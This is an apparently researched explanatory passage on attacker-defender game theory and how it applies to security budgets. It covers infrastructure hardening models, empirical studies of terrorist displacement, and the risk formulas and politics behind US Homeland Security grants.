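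The best plans resemble those for the pumping stations. With a budget of 100, the defender draws a random amount between 0 and 40 and spends that amount at each of the five points, for an average total of 100. The attacker also draws an amount between 0 and 40, but sends it all to one point chosen at random. Each side is equally likely to have the larger amount there, so the system stays secure half the time. With a budget of 200, the defender draws from 0 to 80. The attacker saves its resources on half of the days so that it can match that range on the others, and it succeeds on a quarter of all days.

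The same approach can handle systems with more than one way to work. For example, a defender may need to keep open only one of several routes from a source to a destination, each of which is a weakest-link system.

#### Resources that cover more than one threat

A defender may also be weak against a particular type of attack. In the model of overlapping defences from *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, the attacker has a separate budget for each type of attack and needs only one success.

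For two types of attack, the paper gives the exact solution when one of the defender's resources is specialised and the other is flexible. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the average effective defence against each type, and *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ the attacker's budgets. The defender divides its flexible resource to minimise

*Y*₁/*z*₁ + *Y*₂/*z*₂

If this sum is *S*, the chance of staying secure is 1 − *S*/2 when *S* is at most 1, and 1/(2*S*) when *S* is greater than 1.

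In the paper's illustration, the attacker has 3 units for attack type 1 and 1 unit for attack type 2. The defender has one specialised unit, which works only against type 1, and four flexible units, which work at full strength against type 2 and at 80% strength against type 1. If the defender used all the flexible units against type 2, its chance of staying secure would be about 15%. Moving 55% of them to type 1 would double that chance to about 30%.

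The paper finds that flexibility helps most when the specialised resource is scarce. For more than two types of attack, it proves upper and lower limits on the defender's chance of success but does not prove that they are equal. In a test with five types, the limits differed by less than 0.00000003, which is too little to matter much to a defender.

### Why a ranked list of critical parts can fail

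All-or-nothing models suit a computer system that one breach compromises. But a damaged power grid can usually still supply some of its customers, and the harm from an attack depends on how well the operator can reroute power around the damage. Planners often rank the parts of such a system by importance and protect them in that order until the money runs out.

Suppose a system has three parts. A and B are substitutes, so losing either one alone does no damage, but losing both does damage of 100. Losing C does damage of 30. Ranking the parts by the damage from losing each one alone puts C first and gives A and B no importance. The attacker can strike two parts, and the defender can make one part completely safe.

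| Protected part | Worst attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | A and B | 100 |
| C | A and B | 100 |
| A | B and C | 30 |
| B | A and C | 30 |

Protecting either A or B, which seem unimportant, cuts the loss by 70, while protecting C doesn't reduce it at all. If the attacker could strike only once, the list would be right, because protecting C would then reduce the loss from 30 to zero. Electricity companies routinely check that a grid could still meet demand after losing any single component, and A and B would pass that test because losing just one of them causes no loss.

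A better ranking would not solve the problem, because the best single part to protect may not belong to the best pair. Suppose a network must deliver 100 units of fuel. One route, through station H, can carry 40 units. Another, through stations E and then F, can carry all 100. The attacker can again strike two stations. If the defender can protect only one station, it should choose H, which guarantees 40 units. If it can protect two, it should choose E and F, which guarantee all 100. Protecting H and either E or F would still guarantee only 40.

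Brown and colleagues make the same point with bomb-disposal trucks. A town with one truck would keep it in the centre, but a town with two might put them in two quite different places. In *Operational Energy Vulnerability and Resilience*, a textbook chapter on military energy systems, Eisenberg and Alderson (2024) label defining a system by listing its assets "not recommended".

### Harden, suffer the worst attack, run what is left

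Brown and his colleagues replace the list with a defender-attacker-defender model, which contains three problems nested inside each other:

min over *w* of [ max over *x* of ( min over *y* of *cy* ) ]

In the innermost problem, the operator minimizes the cost of running whatever has survived the attack. In a power grid, *y* is the flow of electricity through each line, and the cost *cy* includes a penalty for unmet demand. The attacker chooses the attack *x* that makes this minimum cost as high as possible. The defender chooses which parts *w* to harden, knowing how the other two will respond. Danskin's missile problem had only the outer two levels, with a formula for the damage instead of an operator.

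Alderson, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense*, advise planners to take the innermost problem from models that the industry already uses and trusts. They object that many published claims about the vulnerability of power grids come from abstract networks that essentially ignore the physics of electricity. The operator need not be a person or a company; in their example of a city's roads and bridges, the innermost problem predicts how drivers will spread over the remaining routes, including the delays from congestion. The defender in that example can build new links as well as harden old ones.

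#### How to solve the three problems

The operator's and attacker's problems can often be merged. If the operator's problem is a linear program, its lowest cost equals the highest value of the dual program. Replacing the operator's minimisation with the dual's maximisation leaves two maximisations, which a computer can solve together. If a destroyed line is modelled as having no capacity, the merged problem multiplies the attacker's choices by the dual variables, which makes it harder to solve. Brown and his colleagues avoid this by modelling a destroyed line as too expensive to use.

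The defender's problem needs a further step, because there are too many possible attacks to list. The usual approach, called decomposition, builds up a short list of the attacks that matter:

1. Choose a defence and find the worst attack against it.
2. Add that attack to the list.
3. Find the defence that looks best against the attacks listed so far, and find the worst attack against that one.
4. Stop when no defence could improve on the best one found.

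With the parts A, B and C, the search begins with no defence and finds the attack on A and B, which causes a loss of 100. Any better defence must protect at least one of those two parts, since otherwise the attacker could repeat the same attack. If the computer tries protecting A, the worst attack is on B and C, with a loss of 30. To reduce the loss below 30, the defender would have to protect a part in each of the two attacks found so far, and B is the only part in both. But when the computer tries protecting B, the attacker strikes A and C, and the loss is again 30. No single part belongs to all three attacks, so 30 is the smallest loss the defender can achieve.

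*Best Response Intersection* presents an exact method that also works by repeatedly solving the attacker's problem. If the defender can protect *k* parts and the attacker can strike *z*, the method solves that problem at most as many times as there are ways to choose *k* things from *k* + *z*. For one protected part and two attacks the limit is three, as in the example. For eight protected parts and four attacks it is 495, although there are more than eight billion ways to choose eight parts out of 69. Each problem may still be hard to solve if the system is large.

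#### A test on a hypothetical grid

Brown and his colleagues tried their model on a standard test grid from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, with 69 power lines and 66 generating units. The attacker could destroy four lines, the defender could protect eight, and each megawatt-hour of unmet demand cost $1,000.

They compared the best defence with a natural rule of thumb, in which a planner first protects the four lines the attacker would most like to destroy and then uses the other four protections as well as possible.

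| Defence | Cost of the worst attack, per hour |
|---|---|
| None | $915,023 |
| Rule of thumb | $538,192 |
| Best defence | $421,028 |

The rule of thumb costs almost 28% more than the best defence, which protects only two of the four lines in the original worst attack. The attacker no longer targets the other two, even though they are unprotected, because losing them did damage mainly when the protected lines were lost too.

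The comparison favors the rule of thumb, since a planner who relied on it would probably not place the other four protections perfectly. But it comes from one grid and assumes that demand is constant, every line takes equally long to repair, and the attacker can strike only lines. In 2006 the team could find the worst attack on a full-size grid but could not solve all three problems together at that scale. By 2011, according to Alderson and colleagues, other work had solved some large and realistic cases for electricity transmission.

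The planner still has to assume how many attacks to prepare for. As with A, B and C, the best part to protect can change with that number, so Brown and colleagues recommend solving the attacker's problem for a range of attack strengths. They also observe that an efficient supply chain tends to have only one route to each customer, so breaking any link cuts somebody off. Adding a few alternative routes or moving spare capacity may then cost much less than hardening every link.

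## How real attackers and defenders behave

The equalising rule assumes that an attacker notices how well each site is protected and strikes the best target given that protection. Records of past terrorism allow a partial test of this assumption, because if attackers do choose this way, hardening one kind of target should shift attacks to other kinds.

### Hijackings, embassies and displacement

Airports in the United States and other countries began using metal detectors in January 1973. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) uses quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 to study how transnational attacks, those that involve more than one country, changed afterward. It predicts the number of each type of attack from the recent numbers of every type, then estimates how much those numbers changed after a new policy began. Hijackings fell after the detectors were introduced,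 while assassinations, kidnappings and other hostage-taking rose.

The United States fortified its embassies in 1976 and again in 1985. Enders and Sandler found that in the long run this reduced barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside, but increased assassinations. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe the change as attackers shifting from embassy grounds to diplomats outside them. They also note that kidnappings replaced hijackings in the 1970s and caused more casualties, so displacement can make attacks more harmful.

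CrimeSolutions' *Metal Detectors and Security Screenings*, a US Department of Justice summary, gives pooled estimates from five studies of airport security. Tighter screening led to about 6 fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 7 more attacks of other kinds. The combined effect on the number of attacks was not statistically significant. This is close to the complete displacement in Powell's model, where the attacker always strikes somewhere. But four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they largely cover the same events. Counting attacks also gives a hijacking that ended peacefully the same weight as a deadly bombing.

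Hijackers faced other changes besides metal detectors. Landes reports in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* that the authorities caught every American hijacker from 1973 to 1976. Courts had been fairly lenient until 1971, but sentences between 1972 and 1974 averaged almost 30 years. Hijacking had also become more dangerous, with 7 of 68 hijackers killed during their attempts from the third quarter of 1971 onwards. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) estimated in *Testing a Rational Choice Model* how several such measures affected the risk of a new attempt, and found that attempts became less likely when metal detectors and police at checkpoints made capture more certain. The evidence that screening reduced hijackings is therefore stronger than the evidence about where the attacks went instead.

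Hijackings rose again between 1978 and 1981 as hijackers found ways around the detectors, and Bandyopadhyay and Sandler conclude that defenders must keep updating such barriers. In Powell's model, by contrast, a given amount of spending always results in the same level of vulnerability.

Attackers have also shifted between types of victim. In *What Do Transnational Terrorists Target?*, Brandt and Sandler (2010) divided attacks into those on officials, the military, businesses and private parties. They used a changepoint model, in which the average rate of attacks jumps at certain dates, to estimate how many jumps there were and when. Private parties became the preferred target as governments fortified the other targets. Authorities also became better at stopping attacks on officials and soldiers, which gave terrorists a reason to choose businesses and private parties.

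This fits the equalising rule, but Brandt and Sandler also link the jumps to state sponsorship, the rise of fundamentalist groups and a growing wish for carnage. A group that wants more deaths would move towards crowds of civilians even if nobody had fortified an embassy. In the model's terms, the attacker's values changed at the same time as the vulnerabilities, so the dates of the jumps cannot fully separate the two effects.

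### When attacks do not move

Criminologists who study situational crime prevention, which tries to make particular crimes harder or riskier to commit, expect less displacement. *The Situational Prevention of Terrorism* (Perry, Apel and colleagues, 2016) lists several objections to Enders and Sandler's work. Different attacks need different skills and resources and serve different purposes. A hijacker in the 1970s usually wanted to bargain with a government, whereas someone who bombs an airliner wants to kill the passengers. Worldwide totals also cannot show that the groups that gave up hijacking took up kidnapping.

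Perry and colleagues used data on attacks and deaths from 1999 to 2011 to study the barrier that Israel began building in the West Bank in 2002, during a wave of suicide bombings. Because Israel built the barrier in sections over several years, they could check whether attackers switched to the gaps. They could also check whether attackers who could no longer enter Israel easily attacked Israeli settlements in the West Bank instead.

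A study of Israel's West Bank barrier found that suicide bombings, other attacks and deaths all fell, with little if any displacement. Attacks also fell on the Palestinian side of the barrier, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. In some places, however, attackers changed their methods, if not their locations, turning to more opportunistic attacks that needed less planning.

The study treats the barrier as a package that includes patrols, checkpoints and military operations, so it cannot isolate the effect of the structure itself. Violence also peaked in the year construction began, so some of the decline might have happened anyway, although Perry and colleagues think outside events are an unlikely explanation.

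Several other studies also find little displacement:

- Hsu (2011), in *Unstoppable?*, tested three security measures for changes in terrorists' weapons, targets and types of attack, and in most cases found no displacement.
- *Incorporating Ideas of Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, a study of animal-rights and environmental attacks, found no displacement after government action against them and some diffusion of benefits.
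- Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, examined whether American security measures after September 2001 pushed attacks onto American targets abroad, and found no support for the idea.

In *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (2020), the same three researchers report that the share of attacks on American targets abroad that killed someone rose from 23% before October 2001 to about 64% afterwards. Excluding Iraq and Afghanistan, the rise was 18 percentage points instead of 41, so the wars account for much of it. A defender who wants to minimise expected loss has to consider the share of attacks that kill as well as the number of attacks.

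Ordinary crime follows a similar pattern. Perry and colleagues cite a review of 102 prevention studies, of which 68 found no displacement and 39 found a diffusion of benefits. They attribute the lack of displacement to the time offenders spend learning to exploit particular places, which makes moving hard.

Incomplete displacement changes the values that go into the equalising rule, but the rule still holds. Suppose, in the first example of the port and the bridge, that the attacker has trained to attack ports, and the difficulty of switching makes a success at the bridge worth only 40 to it instead of 60. The defender should then spend 7.7 units on the port instead of 7, and its expected loss falls from 30 to about 23. A planner who assumed that the attacker could switch effortlessly would spend too much on the bridge.

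### Why terrorists rarely attack infrastructure

Another objection is that planners worry about the wrong sites. In *The Cold War on Terrorism*, Riedman (2017) argues that the Department of Homeland Security protects the sites that a strategic air campaign would target, the few facilities whose loss would paralyse a country. He says terrorists lack the intelligence, people and resources for such a campaign and mostly want attention, so they prefer places that are crowded, visible and easy to enter.

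His evidence comes from the Global Terrorism Database, a public record of attacks around the world. In it, 70% of attacks targeted private citizens, police, the military or governments, and 4.4% targeted utilities or telecommunications. Of 149 attacks in the United States between 1973 and 2014 that killed or injured between one and ten people, two were on utilities. None of the eight American attacks with the most casualties significantly disrupted infrastructure.

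Powell's theory can accommodate much of Riedman's objection. If terrorists care little about water treatment plants, a defender who follows the equalising rule will spend little on them, even if the country depends on them heavily. The objection is a bigger problem for planners who use their own values instead of the attacker's, or who use the zero-sum version of the game because it seems safe.

But a site may have a clean record because it is well protected. Suppose a concert hall is worth 50 to an attacker and an attack there would succeed 80% of the time, for an expected payoff of 40. A power station might escape attack for either of two reasons:

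| | Value to the attacker | Vulnerability | Expected payoff | Expected payoff without protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattractive station | 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Well-protected station | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 100 |

In both cases the attacker always strikes the concert hall, so the database shows no attacks on power stations. Yet spending on the first station is wasted, and the second would become the best target if its protection were removed. Following the equalising rule produces such records because the attacker strikes only one of the sites that the defender has made equally attractive.

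Riedman's discussion of airports partly supports this reply. He writes that hijackers exploited airports when security was minimal, and that the public area outside the checkpoints has since become the attractive target, as in the 2016 Brussels bombing. But he thinks the attackers who struck a concert hall, restaurants and a stadium in Paris in 2015 could probably have damaged infrastructure if they had wanted to. That suggests that this group, at least, was not interested in attacking infrastructure.

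More totals of past attacks will not settle the question, but researchers could test it better by comparing infrastructure of the same kind with different levels of protection, in different countries or before and after a change in security. Attacks should be more common at weakly protected facilities if protection deters terrorists, but rare even there if terrorists are simply not interested. Foiled plots and captured planning documents would help too, because they can show which targets a group considered and why it rejected them. Because defenders tend to protect the sites they think most threatened, researchers would also have to correct for this, or protection could seem to attract attacks.

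Even if the low figure reflects a lack of interest, a small share of attacks could still cause a large share of the expected loss. Riedman answers that terrorist groups could not carry out an attack on that scale. This is a claim about vulnerability, and evidence about the groups' preferences cannot establish it.

### Experiments with people

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the value and vulnerability of every site, so researchers don't have to infer them from behaviour. Mathews and Lowenberg cite experiments by Cadigan and Schmitt (2010), which confirmed that people spend too much on deterrence when their spending harms others. This is the "security race" that Bier predicts among separate owners. These experiments do not show whether a single defender with a fixed budget would find the minmax allocation. In the experiments on the Los Angeles airport schedules, the volunteers played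 attackers, not defenders.

In the example of the port and the bridge, a defender who divided the money in proportion to the sites' values would spend 7.5 on the port and 4.5 on the bridge and expect to lose 33, compared with 30 under the best division. Because the proportional rule does almost as well as the best division here, an experiment would need sites with very different values or vulnerabilities to tell whether people understood the game or were just following that rule.

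### Players who make mistakes

Economists often model mistakes with quantal response, in which a player is more likely to choose better options but does not always choose the best. Azim and Abdallah (2024), in *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games*, apply it to Powell's game with two sites. If *L*(*x*) is the defender's expected loss from spending *x* on the first site, the defender chooses *x* with a probability proportional to

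e^(−λ*L*(*x*))

The number λ measures how accurately the defender chooses. The defender is equally likely to pick any allocation when λ is zero, and almost always picks the best one when λ is large.

Suppose the defender of the port and the bridge follows quantal response with λ = 0.1 and chooses among whole-unit divisions that put two to ten units on the port. It picks the best division about 39% of the time, and its average loss is 37 instead of 30. It puts too many units on the port 39% of the time and too few 22% of the time. Quantal response makes a mistake less likely the more it raises the loss, and each unit too many on the port raises the loss by 6, while each unit too few raises it by 10.

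Azim and Abdallah prove that the chance of choosing the best allocation never falls as λ rises. They call the ratio of the average loss to the lowest possible loss the "price of quantal anarchy", which is about 1.24 in the example above. They also prove an upper limit on this ratio, but the limit is very loose. For one of their simulation setups, with a budget of 10, two equally valuable sites and five possible allocations, the limit is about 110,000, although even the worst allocation loses only about 148 times as much as the best. They used proofs and simulations without human subjects, so their results do not show what λ is for real security planners.

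#### An attacker that errs

Azim and Abdallah leave mistakes by the attacker to later work, but the same approach shows how such mistakes would change the equalising rule. Let the attacker strike each site with a probability proportional to e^(λ × expected payoff). The best defence of the port and the bridge is then:

| λ | How much likelier the attacker is to choose a site worth 20 more | Units on port | Units on bridge | Expected loss |
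|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no likelier | 10 | 2 | 24 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 times | 8.6 | 3.4 | 28.4 |
| 0.05 | 2.7 times | 7.3 | 4.7 | 29.7 |
| No mistakes | always chooses it | 7 | 5 | 30 |

An attacker that chooses targets at random is like a natural disaster, so the defender puts each unit of resources where it prevents the most damage. As the attacker gets better at choosing targets, the best allocation moves steadily towards the equalising one. Against an attacker between these extremes, the defender should leave the bridge somewhat more attractive than the port, because the attacker will not always take advantage of the difference.

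A defender that ignored these mistakes and kept to seven and five would lose 30 whatever the attacker did. When λ is 0.01, that is only 1.6 more than the minimum loss. But planning for random attacks when the attacker is accurate adds 18 to the loss.

#### Misjudged probabilities

Quantal response treats errors as random, but people may also misjudge risks in consistent ways. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, people tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Azim and Abdallah cite work by Abdallah and colleagues (2020) that applied this idea to the defender in the same game.

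A defender with this bias equalises the payoffs it perceives instead of the real ones. Suppose it treats a 30% chance of success as about 33% and a 50% chance as about 45%, as one common formula implies. With seven units spent on the port and five on the bridge, the expected losses are equal, but the port looks more dangerous to the defender. It moves money from the bridge to the port until the two seem equal, at about 7.6 units on the port and 4.4 on the bridge. An attacker that judges the odds correctly then strikes the bridge, and the expected loss rises from 30 to 33.5. Carrying out the plan more carefully would not help, because the defender believes it has already equalised the payoffs.

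### Attackers who are only sometimes strategic

Another way to relax the theory is to suppose that some attackers respond to defences and others do not. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, let the attacker be strategic with probability *q*. A strategic attacker strikes the site with the highest expected damage. A non-strategic one strikes each site *i* with a fixed probability *p*ᵢ, whatever the defender does. Both sides place the same value *L*ᵢ on each site, so the defender minimises

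*q* × max(*L*ᵢ*v*ᵢ) + (1 − *q*) × Σ *p*ᵢ*L*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

The first part alone would give the equalising rule, and the second alone would give the rule for natural disasters.

Shan and Zhuang apply the model to 47 American urban areas, using estimates of property losses from terrorism and the $675 million in federal grants for 2004. In one version, each extra million dollars spent on an area cuts its vulnerability by about 1%, and a non-strategic attacker is equally likely to strike New York or Chicago. The table compares plans under three beliefs about the attacker, with amounts in millions of dollars.

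| | Plan for a strategic attacker | Plan for even odds | Plan for a non-strategic attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 298 | 323 | 400 |
| Chicago | 171 | 195 | 273 |
| San Francisco | 100 | 84 | 0 |
| Washington | 54 | 38 | 0 |
| Los Angeles | 49 | 33 | 0 |
| Philadelphia | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected loss if the attacker is strategic | 20.9 | 24.5 | 57.0 |
| Expected loss if it is not | 20.9 | 16.4 | 7.5 |
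| Expected loss at even odds | 20.9 | 20.5 | 32.3 |

If the attacker is equally likely to be strategic or non-strategic, the best plan produces two levels of expected damage instead of one, with New York and Chicago at 16.4 and the next three areas at 24.5. An extra million spent in New York cuts the damage there by 1%, which helps in the one case in four where a non-strategic attacker strikes it. An extra million spent on the next three areas has to be split among them to keep them level, so it cuts the damage from a strategic attack by only a third of 1%, and the attacker is strategic half the time. The defender has the right balance when both uses reduce expected damage equally. They do here, because a quarter of 16.4 and a sixth of 24.5 are both about 4.1.

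More importantly, the defender gains little by getting this balance right. If the two kinds of attacker are equally likely, the plan for a strategic attacker leads to only about 2% more expected damage than the best plan, while the plan for a non-strategic attacker leads to almost 60% more. The first plan limits the expected damage to 20.9 at any of the 47 areas, whichever kind of attacker appears. The second leaves San Francisco undefended, where a strategic attacker would cause damage of 57. The defender should prefer the second plan only if it is at least 73% sure that the attacker is non-strategic.

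This threshold was the lowest in Shan and Zhuang's main cases. When they varied the budget from zero to $2 billion, the threshold stayed above 58%, although they acknowledge that it falls below 50% in some extreme cases. They conclude that a defender who is unsure whether terrorists are strategic should usually plan as if they were.

In one of their cases, the plan for a strategic attacker is identical to the plan for a non-strategic attacker who is equally likely to strike any of the 47 areas. This result depends on the assumption that each extra million cuts vulnerability by a fixed percentage. The saving from the next million is then proportional to the damage that remains, so equalising the remaining damage also equalises the saving. With the port and the bridge, where each unit removes a fixed amount of vulnerability, the same two beliefs about the attacker lead to different plans.

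Shan and Zhuang also assume that the defender knows exactly how likely a non-strategic attacker is to strike each area. This favours the plan for a non-strategic attacker, since a real planner would have to guess those probabilities. They further assume that a strategic attacker values each area as the defender does, which favours the plan for a strategic attacker, because a defender who misjudges the attacker's values may equalise the wrong payoffs.

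## Use in government security budgets

The $675 million that Shan and Zhuang divided among 47 urban areas came from a real grant programme, which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) still runs to help states and cities prepare for terrorism. DHS says it distributes this money according to risk, but its way of measuring risk and Congress's rules for the grants both depart from the equalising rule.

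### Fixing the threat in advance

The standard official formula is

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that someone attacks a site, and consequence is the loss if the attack succeeds. As in the example of the port and the bridge, a threat estimate fixed in advance misdirects money when the attacker reacts to the defences. Revising the estimate every year may not help.

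In an invented example, a stadium is worth 100 to both attacker and defender, and a station is worth 80. An attack on an undefended site always succeeds, each unit of money spent on a site lowers that probability by 0.1, and the budget is 10 units. Analysts estimate a 70% chance that the attacker will choose the stadium and a 30% chance that he will choose the station. Each unit therefore seems to reduce the expected loss by 7 at the stadium and 2.4 at the station, so the planner spends everything on the stadium and the attacker strikes the station. The next year the analysts raise their estimate for the station to 80% in response, the planner moves all the money there, and the attacker strikes the stadium.

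| | Units on stadium | Units on station | Loss the planner forecasts | Actual expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 | 0 | 24 | 80 |
| Second year | 0 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Equalising rule | 5.6 | 4.4 | 44.4 | 44.4 |

Updating the threat estimate made things worse, because the new estimate described the attacker's response to defences that the planner was about to remove. Even a perfect estimate would not solve the problem. If the analysts put the threat at 44% for the stadium and 56% for the station, each unit spent would reduce the expected loss by 4.4 at either site. The planner would then have no reason to prefer one division to another, but spending everything on the stadium would lead to a loss of 80.

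DHS has sometimes added the terms instead of multiplying them. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, cite a Congressional Research Service analysis of one such scale, which gave a site up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequence and up to 20 for the likelihood of attack. On this scale, a site with 75 points for vulnerability and consequence and no chance of attack outranks one with 50 that terrorists are certain to attack. Mueller and Stewart also quote the National Research Council's 2010 review, which found that most of the department's risk analyses, apart from those of natural disasters, deserved little confidence.

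The current method is vaguer. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Homeland Security Grant Program* (2026), the notice that invites states to apply, describes risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, but doesn't specify the function. The department assesses threat from reports of possible harm, and consequence from figures such as population, economic output and infrastructure. It reviews the data every year, but the notice describes no step for considering where an attacker would go after the money is spent.

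### Guaranteed shares

After 2001, Congress guaranteed each state 0.75% of the money for state terrorism preparedness grants. Bier cites an estimate that these guarantees divided 40% of the total without regard to size, risk or need. Some states divided their own shares in the same way. California, for example, gave every county a base amount of $5,000. An official in a rural county of Washington state complained that the county was receiving equipment that it would not use and that Seattle needed more. Congress created a separate urban programme to direct money to the largest and most threatened cities, but within about a year the programme had grown from seven cities to 80.

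The programme now has three parts. The 2025 figure for states comes from Grants Office's *State Homeland Security Program (SHSP)*, and the other 2025 figures come from FEMA, the DHS agency that manages the grants.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States and territories | $373.5 million | $394.25 million |
| High-risk urban areas | $553.5 million | $584.25 million |
| Border security | $81 million | $85.5 million |
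| Total | $1,008 million | $1,064 million |

The minimum for each state, Washington DC and Puerto Rico is now 0.35% of a sum larger than the state programme, which comes to $4.36 million, or 1.1% of the programme. In 2026, 38 of these 52 places receive exactly the minimum. The guarantees, including smaller ones for four territories, account for $231 million of the state programme, leaving $163 million for the department to divide by risk.

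The urban programme is more selective. DHS compares the 100 most populous metropolitan areas and in 2026 funds 44 of them, with almost a quarter of the money going to the New York area. This largely answers an old complaint that Wyoming gets more per person than New York. Wyoming still gets more from the state programme, about $7 per person compared with $3, but New York State gets about $10 per person when the New York area's urban grant is included.

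The equalising rule gives nothing to a site that starts below θ, so a guarantee for such a site takes money from the others. In the earlier example of four sites with a budget of 110, reserving ten units for the least valuable site would raise θ from 30 to 33.3. But a state contains many sites, and much of the grant money pays for planning, training and equipment that a state can use in more than one place. Bier also mentions "efficient" pork, a subsidy that buys enough votes in Congress to pass more useful spending, but she doubts that this justified a minimum as high as 0.75%.

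#### Conditions on the money

States cannot spend the rest freely either. Under the 2026 rules they must devote at least 35% of their state and urban grants to law enforcement work against terrorism, and at least 30% to five national priorities. The second requirement includes 3% for election security and 10% for border and immigration enforcement. One project can count towards both the 35% and the 30%. FEMA also withholds 20% of each award until the recipient proves it has met a list of election requirements, such as checking the citizenship of registered voters against a federal database.

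Twenty-four state attorneys general and two governors sued over these and other conditions on 23 July 2026. They said in their complaint that $148 million or more could be withheld, according to Xinhua's *More than 24 U.S. states sue Trump administration over conditions on disaster funds* (2026). Smart Cities Dive reported that states had already won a ruling in December 2025 that stopped the administration from moving homeland security money away from states unwilling to enforce immigration law, and that the administration dropped its appeal in May 2026. One version of the 2025 rules omitted the urban programme, but DHS restored it on 1 August 2025, according to *FY25 HSGP Application Updates and Allocations* (2025), a memo from California's emergency services office (Cal OES).

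In an attacker-defender model, each of these conditions constrains how the defender divides the budget. A constraint cannot lower the attacker's best expected payoff below its level under the minmax allocation, and it raises that payoff whenever it moves money away from that allocation. Congress or an administration may have other reasons for imposing a constraint, but the constraint can reduce the damage from a strategic attacker only if the states would otherwise divide the money badly.

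### The bioterrorism review and its appendix

The clearest official dispute over whether to use fixed probabilities or attacker-defender models concerned biological weapons. In 2006 DHS completed an assessment that ranked biological agents by the threat they posed, using a probability tree with 18 stages. Experts estimated how likely the terrorists or the government were to make each choice in the tree. A committee of the National Academies reviewed the work in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008). The committee advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until its faults were corrected, and to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries who watch American preparations and respond.

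*Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments* (Appendix E of the review), by Brown, Carlyle and Wood, shows how the department could do this using the defender-attacker-defender model, with emergency response as the last step. The government invests, for example by stockpiling vaccines, and after the attack it uses what it has bought to limit the harm. In the paper's simplified version, the government must plan this response without knowing exactly which attack has taken place.

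Their numerical example has three possible investments, costing 2, 3 and 5, and three possible attacks. With a budget of 3, the best choice is the second investment, after which the attacks would cause damage of 6, 8 and 7. The government can then respond in two ways, one that reduces the damage from the second and third attacks by 1 each, and one that reduces the damage from the second attack by 2. If it divides its effort equally between them, the second and third attacks both cause damage of 6.5, which is the lowest worst case any division can achieve. This applies the equalising rule to emergency response.

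Repeating the calculation with other budgets shows what more money would buy:

| Budget | Best investments | Worst expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10 |
| 2 | first | 9 |
| 3 | second | 6.5 |
| 5 | first and second | 3.5 |

Buying the second and third investments together would cost 8 and leave the worst damage at 5, so a planner who spent more could end up less safe. The example is small, and a real version would still need experts to estimate the damage for every combination of defence and attack. They would no longer have to guess what the attacker would choose, but the model assumes that the attacker wants to cause as much damage as possible.

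#### Has any agency set a budget this way?

No agency appears to have published a security budget that it set by solving an attacker-defender game. The closest examples are tools that inform decisions or position equipment. Brown and colleagues describe VEGA, a program developed with support from DHS and the Department of Energy that finds an electricity grid's weak points and the best way to defend them. The US Navy has a system for positioning sensors and interceptors against missile attack. Military officers studying at the Naval Postgraduate School have also analysed the vulnerability of more than a hundred infrastructure systems.

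These uses resemble patrol scheduling at airports and ports, where the agency already has guards or ships and must decide where to send them. Dividing a national budget is harder because the planner must compare different kinds of sites and justify the result to everyone who receives less. Much of this work is secret, so an agency may have used such a model without disclosing it. But a government that allocates over half of its state grants by legal guarantee has limited room to apply a model's results.

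### Spending that voters can see

In *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (2007), Ethan Bueno de Mesquita explained why a government might misallocate money even if it understood terrorists perfectly. In his model, the government divides its resources between measures that voters can see, such as airport screening, and general measures that they cannot, such as infiltrating a terrorist group. Voters want a government that takes their safety seriously, but they can judge its effort only by the measures they see. A government that wants to stay in office therefore spends more on visible measures than voters would want if they could see everything.

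This does more harm because terrorists can switch to another kind of attack. Visible measures often protect against only one kind, whereas good intelligence makes every kind harder.

In the earlier example of border defence, with four equal sites and a budget of 60, the best plan spent 30 units on a shared defence and 30 on hardening the sites, which left 11.8% of a site's value at risk. Suppose that the shared defence is intelligence work, which voters cannot see. If a mild bias towards visible spending leads the government to move half of that money to hardening, the share at risk rises only to 13.0%. If a strong bias leads it to move all of the money, the share almost doubles, to 22.3%.

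Visible spending can be worthwhile because attackers see it too, and in some of the models a defender gains from showing its defences. The theory is also hard to test with budget totals. Mueller and Stewart estimate that the United States had added $75 billion a year to its security spending by 2009. About $15 billion of that went on intelligence, but nobody has established what the best share for intelligence would have been.

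### The 1,667 attacks

Mueller, a political scientist, and Stewart, a civil engineer, raise the more basic objection that the whole budget is too large. Part of their argument, which Mueller has made elsewhere, is that potential targets are almost unlimited, so the chance of an attack on any one of them is close to zero, and terrorists who find one target guarded can easily choose another.

Bier and her co-authors reach a similar conclusion for identical sites, but the argument is weaker when a few sites matter much more than the rest. In the four-site example with a budget of 110, adding a thousand more sites worth 10 each would not change the best allocation, because the attacker could already expect 30 from attacking one of the original four.

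The other part of the argument is a cost-benefit calculation. Mueller and Stewart multiply the rate of successful attacks by the loss from each and by the share of the risk that a measure removes. They assume that older security measures and greater public vigilance remove 50% of the risk and that the added spending removes another 45%, which they consider generous. To justify $75 billion a year, the number of attacks would have to be at least

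$75 billion / (loss per attack × 0.45)

| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Car bomb like the one that failed in Times Square in 2010 | $100 million | 1,667 |
| London bombings of July 2005 | $5 billion | 33 |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 0.83 |
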